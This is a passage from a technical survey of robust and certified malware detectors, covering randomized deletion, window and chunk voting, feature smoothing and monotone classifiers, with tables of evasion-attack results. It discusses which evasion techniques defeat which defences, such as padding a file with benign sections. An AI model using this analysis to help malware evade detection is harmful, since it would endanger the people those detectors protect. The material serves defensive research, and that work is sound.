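| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 edits |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 edits |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 edits |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 edits |
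| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 edits |
| VTFeed | none (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | none |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 edits |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 edits |

With 99.5% of bytes deleted on Sleipnir2, 91% of the test files were classified correctly and certified against at least 128 edits. The median certificate covered 137 edits, which is almost the maximum, so the vote was practically unanimous on at least half of the files. But 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the collection.

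The drop in accuracy again understates the increase in missed malware. On Sleipnir2, the share of malware missed rose from 1.8% to 6.8%. Half of the VTFeed files are malicious, so the accuracy figures imply that the smoothed detector missed about 15% of malware at 97% deletion and about a quarter at 99%, compared with about 2% for ordinary MalConv. The paper's text says that accuracy on VTFeed fell by no more than 7 points, which is true only at 97% deletion.

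It is surprising that the detector works at all. At 99.5% deletion, a 250 KB file shrinks to about 1,250 bytes, which were on average 200 bytes apart in the original, so hardly any instruction or text string survives intact. Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier relies on properties that survive deletion, such as how often each byte value occurs, or on evidence repeated throughout the file. They also suspect that the datasets are easy to classify. This seems likely for Sleipnir2, whose benign and malicious files come from very different sources. The larger losses on VTFeed, where all the files came from one feed, support this explanation.

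The method can also use a disassembler to find whole machine instructions and delete those instead of single bytes. Rewriting all the bytes of one instruction then counts as only one edit, but inserting one byte may change how the disassembler divides up the code after it, which would count as many edits. At 99.5% deletion, this version was 96.8% accurate on Sleipnir2 and had a median certificate of 137 changed instructions or other chunks.

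Certification is slow. Certifying the VTFeed test set took 500 hours, or about a minute per file, while ordinary MalConv classified the whole set in four minutes. The code was not optimized, and most of the time went into making the copies. For a 1 MB file, making 1,000 copies took about nine seconds on a CPU, and classifying them took less than a tenth of a second on a GPU.

### Attacks larger than the certificate

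To put 128 bytes in perspective, Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of signatures on VTFeed files and found that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches. Editing those bytes would defeat the signature. Attacks on neural networks are often much larger. The researchers tried five published ones against ordinary MalConv and against a version that deleted 97% of the bytes, whose certificates cover at most 22 edits. The table gives the share of initially detected files that evaded each detector in at least one of five attempts:

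| Attack | Median edits | Ordinary, Sleipnir2 | Smoothed, Sleipnir2 | Ordinary, VTFeed | Smoothed, VTFeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Changing the unused DOS header | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving code to a new section (white-box) | 17 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Overwriting unused bytes (white-box) | 35 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
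| Adding sections from benign files | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

Only the header attacks make few enough edits for a certificate to cover, and they hardly worked against ordinary MalConv either. Smoothing did reduce evasion by attacks that move code, which make far more edits than any of the certificates cover. Against attacks that overwrite bytes, smoothing reduced evasion on one collection and increased it on the other.

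The last row shows the additive attack, GAMMA. Its success rate on Sleipnir2 drops from 99.2% to 54.1% with smoothing, but the attacker could do better without ever querying the smoothed detector. When Huang and colleagues reused the files they had made to attack ordinary MalConv, 99.6% evaded the smoothed version on Sleipnir2 and 100% did on VTFeed. The VTFeed files included some that had failed to fool ordinary MalConv.

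Voting gives little protection here because random deletion barely changes the proportion of benign content in a file. If nine tenths of the altered file comes from benign programs, so does about nine tenths of nearly every copy voted on, and the votes all shift together. Ordinary MalConv may still find one intact malicious pattern, but deletion breaks such patterns up.

A recent benchmark found the same weakness in several networks. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, trained 30 Windows detectors on the same 600,000 files and attacked them with altered versions of 5,000 malicious programs. Their robustness score is roughly the detection rate averaged over attacks of increasing size, up to several megabytes. The classification times below follow from their speed scores:

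| Network | F1, ordinary | F1, with deletion | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, with deletion | Seconds per file, ordinary | Seconds per file, with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| Avast's network | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.9 |

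Deletion made the two most robust networks less robust and the other two only slightly more robust. The comparison even favoured smoothing, because the researchers made the altered files to fool other detectors and never attacked the smoothed ones directly. BBDnn may score highly because it reads only the first 100 KB of a file, which excludes much of the added content.

Ponte and colleagues used only 100 copies per file and cut files to fit each network. They computed no certificates, because that would have taken about 4,000 copies per file. They adjusted the ordinary detectors to a false positive rate of 1% but let the smoothed detectors decide by majority vote, so the F1 figures are not strictly comparable.

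The disagreement over RS-Del is mainly about whether the number of edits sensibly measures an attacker's effort. Huang and colleagues argue that it does, because many attacks work in rounds and each round adds more edits. They concede that attacks with millions of edits arguably fall outside their assumptions. Gibert and colleagues object that 128 bytes is far below the thousands that strong attacks use, and they propose voting over separate pieces of a file instead. Gimenez and colleagues reject the measure because a malware author only needs the program to keep working and has no reason to keep the changes small. They are right about additive attacks, since appending a megabyte takes no more effort than appending a byte.

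### Deletion rates that depend on length

With a fixed deletion rate, a 50 KB file and a 5 MB file get the same certificate, although the larger one could probably still be classified with more of its bytes deleted. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore increases the rate with length. For an input of n elements, the rate is 1 − k/n, with a minimum for short inputs, so the copies of long inputs all keep about k elements. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups inputs by length and searches for the best k in each group.

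The earlier proof no longer works, because an insertion lengthens the input, which changes its deletion rate. Each copy's probability then rises or falls by a factor that depends on how many elements the copy keeps. The new certificate assumes the worst case, in which the correct votes came from the copies whose probability falls the most. An algorithm then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that totals one edit, then two, and so on, until it can no longer guarantee the verdict.

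The tests used text instead of malware, drawn from two collections of reviews, a collection of spam and a collection of unreliable news. The average certificate was more than 50% larger than with a fixed rate, while accuracy was at most two percentage points lower. *AdaptDel* also reports that the median number of altered texts covered grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This amounts to about six more edits at most, because RoBERTa, the language model in the tests, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by at least that much.

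For malware, an adaptable rate would mainly help large files. If the copies keep about 1,250 bytes and the threshold is one half, the argument about inserted bytes limits the certificate to about 0.06% of a file's length. A 5 MB program could then get a certificate for up to about 2,800 inserted bytes instead of 138. An attacker would still easily exceed that limit by adding a few benign sections.

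In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) smooth features instead of bytes. They divide the 2,381 EMBER features into groups of about 50 and make 50 copies of each file's features. In each copy, they set a random fifth of the groups to zero and add noise to a tenth of the remaining features. Boosted trees classify each copy, and they derive a certificate from the margin of the vote.

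The vote alone seems unable to guarantee much with so few deletions. If an attacker changes one group of features, the change remains in four fifths of the copies. All of those copies could switch to "benign", leaving only 20% of the votes for "malicious" even if the original vote was unanimous. The added noise does not solve this, because it leaves most features unchanged. A sound certificate would need further assumptions about the trees, such as a limit on how much one group can change their output. Appended content can also change several groups at once, including those that describe the file's size, byte frequencies and text strings.

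## Voting over separate pieces of a file

Random deletion leaves some added content in every copy of a file, so a large addition can change all the votes. A defender can instead cut the file into consecutive pieces and classify each one separately. Added content then affects only the votes on the pieces that contain it.

The idea comes from image classification, where an attacker may cover part of a picture with a patch. In 2020 Levine and Feizi proposed de-randomized smoothing, which classifies an image many times, each time using only one narrow band of pixels. A small patch appears in only a few of the bands. There are few enough bands to classify them all instead of a random sample, so the certificates hold with certainty rather than with the 95% confidence of those from random deletion.

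### Windows that vote

Saha, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DRSM*, adapted the method to Windows executables, with MalConv as the underlying classifier:

1. Take the first 2 MB of the file and divide them into n windows of equal size w.
2. Ignore windows that contain only padding.
3. Let MalConv label each remaining window without seeing the others.
4. Follow the majority, and count a tie as malicious.

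In training, every window gets the label of the file it comes from.

Suppose an attacker changes p bytes in a row. They can touch at most

Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1

windows, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and the extra 1 allows for a change that straddles a boundary. Each window that switches sides takes one vote from "malicious" and gives one to "benign", so the margin shrinks by two. If n_m windows vote malicious and n_b vote benign, the file stays flagged as long as

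n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ

This holds whatever bytes the attacker chooses and however well they know the classifier.

With eight windows of 256 KB, a change of 200 KB can touch two windows, so the certificate needs a margin of four votes, or at least 6 to 2. The worst outcome is then a 4–4 tie. With 24 windows of about 85 KB, the same change can touch four windows, so the margin must be eight, or 16 to 8. The required share of malicious votes falls from 75% to 67% because the four small windows cover less of the file than the two large ones.

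### Accuracy against certified size

Public collections of benign programs are scarce because of copyright, so Saha and colleagues gathered about 15,500 from download sites such as SourceForge and CNET. They collected a similar number of malicious files from VirusShare, a malware repository. They trained on these files and on VTFeed but tested only on the new collection. The new collection was a harder test than VTFeed. A MalConv model trained on older data was 98.9% accurate on VTFeed but flagged 12% of the new benign programs as malicious.

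Certified accuracy is the share of all test files, benign and malicious, that the detector classifies correctly and that no change of the given size can overturn:

| Windows | Accuracy | Certified, 80 KB changed | Certified, 240 KB changed | Certified, 480 KB changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary MalConv) | 98.6% | none | none | none |
| 4 | 98.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 40.9% | 40.9% | 18.9% |
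| 12 | 95.9% | 46.2% | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 49.2% | 31.8% | 17.0% |
| 20 | 91.2% | 52.7% | 38.8% | 21.8% |
| 24 | 90.2% | 54.0% | 45.1% | 21.3% |

Using more windows certifies more files against small changes, though the gain is uneven for larger changes. It also raises the error rate from 1.8% to 9.8%. Saha and colleagues explain that a smaller window is less likely to contain enough evidence for a reliable label.

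Even the best version certifies barely half of the files against an 80 KB change. Many of the rest are probably too short, because even the smallest certificate requires a margin of four, so at least four windows have to vote. A file must be longer than about 256 KB to have four voting windows in the 24-window version, and longer than 1.5 MB in the four-window version.

Smaller windows don't always reduce accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Classifiers* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported 99.4% accuracy with 10 KB windows. The test used only 13,000 files, which may have been easier to classify.

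### Attacks on DRSM

For each detector, Saha and colleagues attacked 200 malicious files that it had flagged. The table gives the share that then evaded it:

| Attack | MalConv | MalConv, non-negative | 4 windows | 8 windows | 24 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appending 10 KB | 82.5% | 23.5% | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| Filling gaps between sections | 79.5% | 17% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 1% |
| Inserting bytes into the DOS header | 98% | 26.5% | 72% | 78% | 1% |
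| Overwriting the DOS header | 49.5% | 58% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 1% |
| Moving code | 89.5% | 67.5% | 42% | 35.5% | 1% |
| Adding benign sections (GAMMA) | 24% | 45.5% | 4% | 1.5% | 1% |

The non-negative MalConv again did worse than the ordinary one against benign sections. It probably has the two-output fault described earlier, because Saha and colleagues describe it as constrained only in its last layer and their MalConv ends in a softmax. Gibert and colleagues say that the non-negative model in the 2019 evasion contest had the same fault.

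Inserting bytes near the start of the file worked well against DRSM with few windows. Saha and colleagues suggest that the insertion shifts the later windows. If so, the certificate does not cover this attack either. Their threat model includes insertions, but their formula counts only the windows that contain the new bytes, and an insertion also alters every window after it. The certificate is therefore sound for overwriting and appending but not for insertion.

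Overwriting the DOS header got 41.5% of the files past the versions with four and eight windows. Shifting cannot explain this, because overwriting the header doesn't move any content. Many of these files may have been too short to fill more than one or two windows, so the verdict would depend on the window containing the header.

Each attack evaded the 24-window version on about two files in 200. This version may resist attacks partly because it flags more files in general. Its errors on unaltered files could be mostly false positives, but Saha and colleagues don't report those separately. Their attacks also targeted the underlying MalConv rather than the vote, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew the window size could try to alter every window.

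### Chunks aligned with the file's sections

*Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors* (Gibert, Zizzo and Le, 2023) presents a similar detector to defend against overwritten and appended bytes. Gibert and colleagues' 2024 paper, which criticized random deletion for its small certificates, extends this defense to inserted bytes. The detector splits files into chunks of 512 to 4,096 bytes, much smaller than DRSM's windows.

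To stop an insertion from shifting later chunks, the detector first pads the header and every section with zero bytes to a multiple of the chunk size. Every section then begins with a new chunk, so if an attacker adds a section or extends an existing one, the chunks of all the other sections stay the same. Saha and colleagues had considered using sections but expected this to require disassembling the file. The padding needs only the section table. The padding doesn't help if the attacker inserts bytes in the middle of a section, and the certificate excludes that case.

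The rule for overwritten bytes is the same as DRSM's. For inserted bytes, Gibert and colleagues require only half the margin:

n_m ≥ n_b + Δ

A new chunk adds a benign vote but takes no malicious vote away, so it shrinks the margin by one instead of two. This argument has a small gap, because the inserted bytes may also fill up an existing chunk and flip its vote, which shrinks the margin by two where the formula counts one. A margin of Δ + 1 would be safe.

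A 100 KB file has 200 chunks of 512 bytes. If 180 vote malicious and 20 vote benign, the margin is 160. Under the safer rule, the file stays flagged after an insertion of up to 158 chunks (79 KB) or an overwrite of up to 39.5 KB. For a file of the same size, random deletion with a majority threshold can certify at most 138 bytes.

The experiments used BODMAS, a collection of Windows files from 2019 and 2020, limited to 77,000 files of at most 1 MB. The oldest files served for training and the newest for testing. With MalConv and 512-byte chunks, certified accuracy was as follows:

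| Size of the change, as a share of the file | Overwritten bytes | Inserted bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 80% | 0% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are much higher than DRSM's, though the data differ. Small chunks help because they give even a short file many votes. A 10,000-byte file has 20 chunks of 512 bytes but only three of 4,096 bytes, and an attacker who can alter two of those three controls the majority vote.

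Using tiny pieces lowered accuracy on unaltered test files only slightly, from 97.0% for ordinary MalConv to 96.1%. Accuracy fell more for Avast's network, from 98.4% to 86.9% on the validation files and from 98.7% to 96.2% on the test files. Gibert and colleagues give no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. About half of the files were benign, so an accuracy of 96% could mean several false alarms per hundred benign programs.

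The detector is fast because it reads each byte only once. MalConv with chunks took 0.05 seconds per file on a CPU, four times as long as ordinary MalConv.

Gibert and colleagues also attacked 500 malicious files, using a genetic algorithm to choose the added bytes. The table shows the share that each version of MalConv still detected:

| Attack | Ordinary | Random deletion | Chunks | Certified with chunks |
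|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appending bytes and filling gaps (10,000 bytes) | 85.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| Inserting 4,096 bytes after the headers | 35.6% | 77.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Adding benign sections (GAMMA) | 26.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Enlarging the gaps between sections | 22.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| All combined | 33.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

The comparison with random deletion may be unfair. Gibert and colleagues write that they deleted 3% of the bytes, as in the original paper by Huang and colleagues. But the attack tests in that paper deleted 97% and kept 3%. If the description is accurate, the results in the table are for a much weaker defence than the one Huang and colleagues proposed. The certified column doesn't depend on this deletion rate, or on how thoroughly the genetic algorithm searched.

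*A Robust Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors* (Gibert, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024) makes each chunk a fixed share of the file instead of a fixed number of bytes. The detector takes chunks either at random positions or in order from start to end, and they may overlap. For example, 100 chunks that each cover 5% of the file overlap their neighbours by 80%. The paper offers no certificate.

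Both versions were about 97.5% accurate, compared with 98.0% for ordinary MalConv. On validation files, accuracy was 87% with chunks of 1% of the file and almost 96% with chunks of 5%. In a test against GAMMA that limited the altered files to twice their original size, the two versions detected about 95% of the malicious files and ordinary MalConv detected 42%.

### Noise on groups of features

Giri and colleagues also rely on a vote, but each voter sees most of the file's EMBER features, a few of them with added noise, instead of a piece of the file. The certificate is a radius

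R = σ Φ⁻¹(q)

where σ is the strength of the noise and q is a lower bound on the true share of votes for the verdict, with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The verdict is supposed to hold for every feature vector within a distance R of the original, where the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences.

In the paper's example, 90 of 100 copies vote malicious, q is about 0.78 and σ is 0.3, which gives a radius R of 0.23. Even a unanimous vote among the 50 copies used in the experiments gives less than 0.3 at that noise level. The paper mentions no rescaling of the features. Without it, appending a single byte raises the file size by 1, which is more than either radius, so the guarantee covers almost nothing an attacker would do.

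The formula also assumes that every feature of every copy receives noise, but here only about 8% of the features do. Giri and colleagues have therefore not proved even the small radius.

Their experiments provide little evidence about added content. The researchers rewrote malicious programs with a tool that changes the machine instructions but not the behaviour. Ordinary boosted trees detected 99.80% of the rewritten programs and the smoothed version 99.86%, so the tool posed no real threat to either. A gap appeared only when the researchers also disturbed the features of the rewritten files directly. At the highest level of disturbance, detection fell to 84.1% for the ordinary trees and stayed at 99.6% for the smoothed ones. But the smoothed trees had been trained on the same kind of disturbance, and the test did not require a working program with the disturbed features.

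### When added pieces outvote the malware

Certificates for chunks run out when the added content is as large as the file, and this is not because the proof is loose. Added pieces vote too. Suppose a file has m pieces and a share a of them vote malicious. If an attacker appends x pieces that all vote benign, the majority still flags the file only if

x ≤ (2a − 1)m

Even if the classifier labels every original piece malicious, the attacker wins the vote by adding slightly more content than the file's own length. Changing the piece size doesn't help, since it changes m and x in the same proportion.

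Gibert and colleagues acknowledge this and found that detection fell sharply once the added benign code was as large as the original file. They answer that the defence at least forces attackers to add a lot, whereas a few hundred bytes can fool other detectors. That helps against attacks that have to optimize every byte, but it matters less against an attacker who copies sections from benign programs. The version without a certificate, whose chunks grow with the file, has the same problem because the share of benign chunks rises with the share of benign content.

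DRSM's 2 MB limit gives long files some protection. A 1.5 MB file fills six of the eight windows, so if all six vote malicious, appended content can add at most two benign votes. But a 200 KB file fills only part of one window. The other seven contain padding and don't vote until the attacker fills them with benign content, which makes the vote at least 7 to 1 for benign. The limit can also help the attacker, since enough content placed before the malicious code pushes it out of the part that DRSM reads.

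A different voting rule could reduce the problem. If the detector flags a file when a share t of its pieces look malicious, it tolerates additions of up to

x ≤ (a/t − 1)m

With the threshold t at 10%, a file whose pieces all vote malicious stays flagged until the attacker adds nine times its length. But the detector will also flag a harmless program if one in ten of its pieces looks suspicious.

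Counting the malicious pieces instead of taking their share would remove the limit, because new pieces cannot lower the count as long as the old ones stay intact. But longer benign programs would collect more false votes. If the classifier wrongly suspects 1% of benign 512-byte chunks, a 100 KB program has about two suspicious chunks and a 10 MB program about 200. The lowest possible threshold flags a file for one suspicious piece. This is equivalent to taking the maximum over the pieces, which added content cannot dilute, as Herzog and colleagues explain. Saha and colleagues used a majority vote, as did Gibert and colleagues.

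A majority vote can also miss malware that nobody has padded. If 20 KB of malicious code sits in an otherwise legitimate 1 MB installer, it fills about 40 of 2,048 chunks. Even if the classifier labels every chunk correctly, the file will be classed as benign by 2,008 votes to 40. Training makes this harder to correct, because it labels every chunk of a malicious file as malicious, even those containing ordinary library code. Gibert and colleagues admit that this assumption may not hold and suggest labelling chunks individually.

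Their test files rarely had this problem. A certificate against an insertion of 90% requires about 95% of a file's chunks to vote correctly, and 43% of the files in BODMAS had such a certificate. It is unlikely that so many malicious files contain harmful code in nearly every chunk, so the classifier probably detects other traits found throughout the file, such as the output of a particular packer. If an attacker moves the harmful code into a large legitimate program, the resulting file lacks most of those traits.

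Saha and colleagues suggest replacing the vote with a layer that learns how much weight to give each window, since the header is often more informative than the data. That layer would also need constraints, or benign windows could again cancel malicious ones. Even without it, the separate labels are useful to analysts. Gibert and colleagues use them to map which chunks of each file look malicious, and the 40 chunks in the installer would stand out on such a map even though they are outvoted.

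## Which features an attacker can only increase

Vote-based certificates cover only a limited amount of change. Gimenez and colleagues instead consider an attacker who can apply a fixed set of transformations, such as adding a section, any number of times. Whether a detector withstands this attacker depends on its features as much as on its classifier.

### An ordering of programs

Let M be the set of transformations that the attacker can carry out. Gimenez and colleagues write

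P ⪯ P′

if some sequence of transformations from M turns program P into program P′. Every program precedes itself, because the attacker can leave it alone. If P precedes P′ and P′ precedes P″, then P also precedes P″. Many pairs have no order, since the attacker cannot turn either program into the other. Two different programs can also precede each other, for example if the attacker can swap a system call for an equivalent one and swap it back.

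Let φ(P) be the feature vector of P, f the classifier's score and τ the threshold. The detector is robust if, whenever P ⪯ P′,

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

This condition prevents any number of transformations from turning a malicious verdict into a benign one, but a transformation may still turn a benign verdict into a malicious one.

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, had already defined an attacker by chains of allowed transformations. They studied classifiers that guess who wrote a piece of source code, where any change in the predicted author counts as a successful attack. They put two programs in the same group if a chain of allowed transformations connects them, ignoring the direction of each transformation, and observed that a classifier is robust exactly when it gives every program in a group the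 same label.

Requiring a detector to give the same answer before and after an attacker adds features would be useless against additive attacks. For any two programs P and Q, adding all of Q's features to P gives the same feature vector as adding all of P's features to Q. P and Q would therefore have to receive the same answer, so only a detector that always gives the same answer would be robust. The one-sided condition requires only that added features never turn a flagged program into one that passes, so a detector may flag the combined program and still pass Q.

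### Robust detectors and monotone detectors

A feature map φ is monotone if P ⪯ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) in every feature, so the attacker can only raise features. A monotone feature map with a monotone classifier f is robust, because φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) implies f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), and a score that had reached the threshold stays at or above it.

Incer and colleagues used the same reasoning to sort features by the direction in which attackers can change them. The ordering makes that judgment precise by requiring the defender to show that no transformation in M can lower any feature.

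The second result is the converse: every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on transformed features. Gimenez and colleagues rank all feature vectors by the score that the detector gives them. A function g maps each vector to a new one so that a higher score always means a higher new vector, and a function h goes back by choosing one original vector for each new one. Vectors that share a new vector also share a score, so

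f(φ(P)) = f(h(g(φ(P))))

and the combined function f∘h is monotone in the new features.

The simplest version has a single new feature, the detector's own score, and a classifier that compares it with the threshold τ. Any detector can be rewritten this way, but if the detector is robust, the attacker should not be able to lower the new feature.

The proof has a small gap. It assumes that an attack on a robust detector never lowers the score, but the definition only requires the score to stay above the threshold. With τ = 0.5, an attack could lower the score from 0.9 to 0.8 and the detector would still meet the definition. Using the verdict (1 for malicious, 0 for benign) as the new feature instead of the score closes the gap.

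Monotonicity by itself does not reduce accuracy, because if an accurate robust detector exists, an equally accurate monotone one also exists, given the right features. But the proof builds those features from the robust detector the defender is looking for, so it does not show how to find them.

### Why byte histograms break the guarantee

The EMBER features include a histogram that gives each of the 256 byte values' share of the file. Gimenez and colleagues point out that such features are not monotone. An attacker who cannot remove any of a program's bytes can still lower one value's share by adding bytes with other values. If a 100,000-byte file contains 20,000 bytes with the value 204, their share is 20%. Appending 100,000 bytes with other values reduces it to 10%.

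Shares also make the monotonicity constraint almost meaningless. They always add up to 1, so if no share is lower in one file than in another, the two histograms must be identical. The constraint therefore never compares files with different histograms, and it doesn't restrict how a classifier uses the shares. For example, a classifier can give a weight of 10 to every byte value except zero. All its weights are non-negative, but these features contribute

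10(1 − s₀)

to the score, where s₀ is the share of zero bytes. If s₀ is 0.2, the contribution is 8. An attacker who doubles the file's length with zero bytes raises s₀ to 0.6 and lowers the contribution to 4.

Absolute counts avoid the problem, as in the monotone part of PEberus. Averages can often be fixed in a similar way, by using the total instead. Entropy, for example, measures how unpredictable the bytes are, and packed code has a high entropy. Appending bytes can lower a section's average entropy per byte, but never its total. A section of 1,024 bytes in which each value occurs four times has an entropy of 8 bits per byte, the maximum. If an attacker appends 1,024 zero bytes, the average falls to about 5 bits per byte, but the total rises from 8,192 to about 10,200 bits.

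Hashed features are harder to judge. Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Windows Malware Detectors*, explain that EMBER hashes the names of imported functions, which maps many names to a smaller set of numbers. If the hashing method adds 1 for some names and subtracts 1 for others, as common methods do, adding an import can lower a feature's value.

### Forty features chosen by hand

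Gimenez and colleagues replaced the EMBER features with 40 that an attacker who has only the finished program can't easily lower. These include the number of sections, the total entropy of a section, and the number of functions in the program's import list. Removing an import usually requires the source code, which criminals who buy ready-made malware may not have. Other features record signs of tampering, such as a missing signature or a changed DOS stub (a leftover piece of code near the start of the file).

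Several models were trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs. The malware in the test set came from 550 families, none of which were in the training set. Each model was then tested with eight attacks on 200 malicious files it had detected. Robustness is the share of these files that the model still detected under all eight attacks.

| Model | AUC, EMBER | Robustness, EMBER | AUC, 40 features | Robustness, 40 features |
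|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.975 | 75.0% | 0.923 | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 0.927 | 73.5% | 0.762 | 100% |
| Neural network | 0.916 | 82.0% | 0.899 | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 0.874 | 71.5% | 0.690 | 100% |
| Random forest | 0.962 | 81.0% | 0.946 | 98.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.886 | 0% | 0.837 | 93.5% |

With EMBER features, the monotone trees were no more robust than the ordinary ones, since the difference of three files out of 200 is well within chance. The monotone network did clearly worse than the ordinary one. A monotone classifier offers no guarantee when attackers can lower its features, and it also cannot use evidence that a file is benign.

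With the 40 features, both monotone models resisted every attack, as the first result predicts. But nearly all the improvement came from the features, not monotonicity. Nearest neighbours, a method that labels a file by the most similar training files, went from resisting no attacks to resisting 93.5%. For the boosted trees, the constraint kept only two more files from evading detection, and it made the AUC much lower. The AUC probably fell because most of the features grow with the size of a program, and big legitimate programs also have many sections and imports.

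Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest with the 40 features the best compromise. That is reasonable if real attackers will behave as the eight attacks do. But the random forest has no guarantee against added content, so an attacker who knew the 40 features could look for additions that lower its score. The monotone models would also withstand that attacker.

### Learning which features to merge

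Choosing features by hand requires an expert and discards a lot of information. Gimenez and colleagues therefore designed ERDALT, a neural network that learns from example attacks how to combine fragile features into safer ones.

It starts from the change that a transformation T makes to a program's features, which they call a perturbation vector:

δ = φ(T(P)) − φ(P)

CreateFile and CreateFileEx are interchangeable calls, and replacing one CreateFile with one CreateFileEx changes their counts by δ = (−1, 1). If ERDALT's first layer combines the two counts with weights u and v, this replacement changes the layer's output by v − u, so v must be at least u to keep the output from falling. If the attacker can also make the opposite replacement, u must be at least v, so the weights must be equal and the output is a multiple of the sum of the counts. If the attacker can also add useless calls,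 the weights cannot be negative.

The full network has a linear layer L, with no constants or activation functions, followed by a monotone network. Training tries to make every output of L(δ) zero or more for every known perturbation vector. If it succeeds, the network is robust to any sequence of these changes. After n transformations, the features have changed by δ₁ + … + δₙ, and because L is linear, its output has changed by

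L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0

The inputs to the monotone network have therefore not fallen, and neither has the score.

This proof has two conditions. Every output of L(δ) must be non-negative, but training only penalizes negative outputs, so some may remain. The transformations must also produce a finite set of perturbation vectors, all known during training. To meet this second condition, Gimenez and colleagues assume that a transformation changes every program's features by the same amount. This assumption holds for replaced calls but not for byte shares, because appending 1,000 bytes changes the histogram of a small file far more than that of a large one.

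No informative linear combination of the byte shares alone is safe. If each byte value has a weight, the combination equals the average weight of the bytes in the file. An attacker can lower that average by appending bytes with the lowest weight, unless all the weights are equal, in which case the combination contains no information. Adding a multiple of the file's size could offset the drop, but the size would then dominate the result for large files.

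ERDALT relies heavily on such features. Gimenez and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that keeps only the features that no known attack lowers. The simpler method kept none of the byte features and 2% of the string features, whereas ERDALT used 85% and 94%. ERDALT's combinations of features may resist the attacks in its training data but fail when an attacker chooses different bytes. Gimenez and colleagues describe ERDALT as empirically robust and not certified.

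Wang and colleagues instead rewrite every program into a standard form, for example by replacing one kind of loop with another, and train and test the classifier only on the rewritten programs. An attacker then can't change the classifier's input by switching between equivalent forms.

They also show that merging can lower the best possible accuracy. The best possible classifier gives each group of merged programs its most common label. Suppose that 65 programs call CreateFile, of which 60 are malicious, and 35 call CreateFileEx, of which 10 are malicious. A classifier that distinguishes the two calls can label 60 + 25 = 85 of the 100 programs correctly. After merging, the best classifier labels them all malicious and is right for 70. Each extra transformation in the attacker's set can join more groups, which can lower the best possible accuracy but never raise it.

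### ERDALT against feature selection and adversarial training

The main alternative is adversarial training, which needs no special features. Gimenez and colleagues gave each defence the same 1,033 altered programs and used EMBER features throughout:

| Defence | Model | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neural network | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| Feature selection | Random forest | 0.952 | 100% |
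| Feature selection | Boosted trees | 0.938 | 100% |
| Feature selection | Monotone boosted trees | 0.867 | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest | 0.976 | about 95% |
| Adversarial training | Boosted trees | 0.976 | about 95% |
| Adversarial training | Monotone boosted trees | 0.927 | about 95% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 0.930 | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | Neural network | 0.855 | 100% |

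A random forest with selected features had a higher AUC than ERDALT, resisted every attack, and needs no new kind of network. Adversarially trained trees were about as robust as ERDALT and ranked files much better. ERDALT's advantage is over other monotone models, since it had a higher AUC than the monotone trees with selected features.

Removing the classifier's parts one at a time shows how each affects robustness. The linear layer alone raised the ordinary network's robustness from 82.0% to 91.0% and its AUC from 0.916 to 0.943. Making the remaining layers monotone as well raised robustness to 96.0% but lowered the AUC to 0.930. The monotone constraint therefore helps once the features are suitable, but without the linear layer it lowered robustness to 71.5%.

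The test was small and fairly easy. Each attack had only 60 seconds per file, while a real attacker can take days. All eight attacks came from the same software package, and none used knowledge of the model's internals. Even a model that resists all 200 attacked files could still have a true evasion rate of about 1.5%. The altered programs used in training also came from that package, so the test is weak evidence of how well any of the three defences would work against a new kind of attack.

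### Adversarial training against unfamiliar attacks

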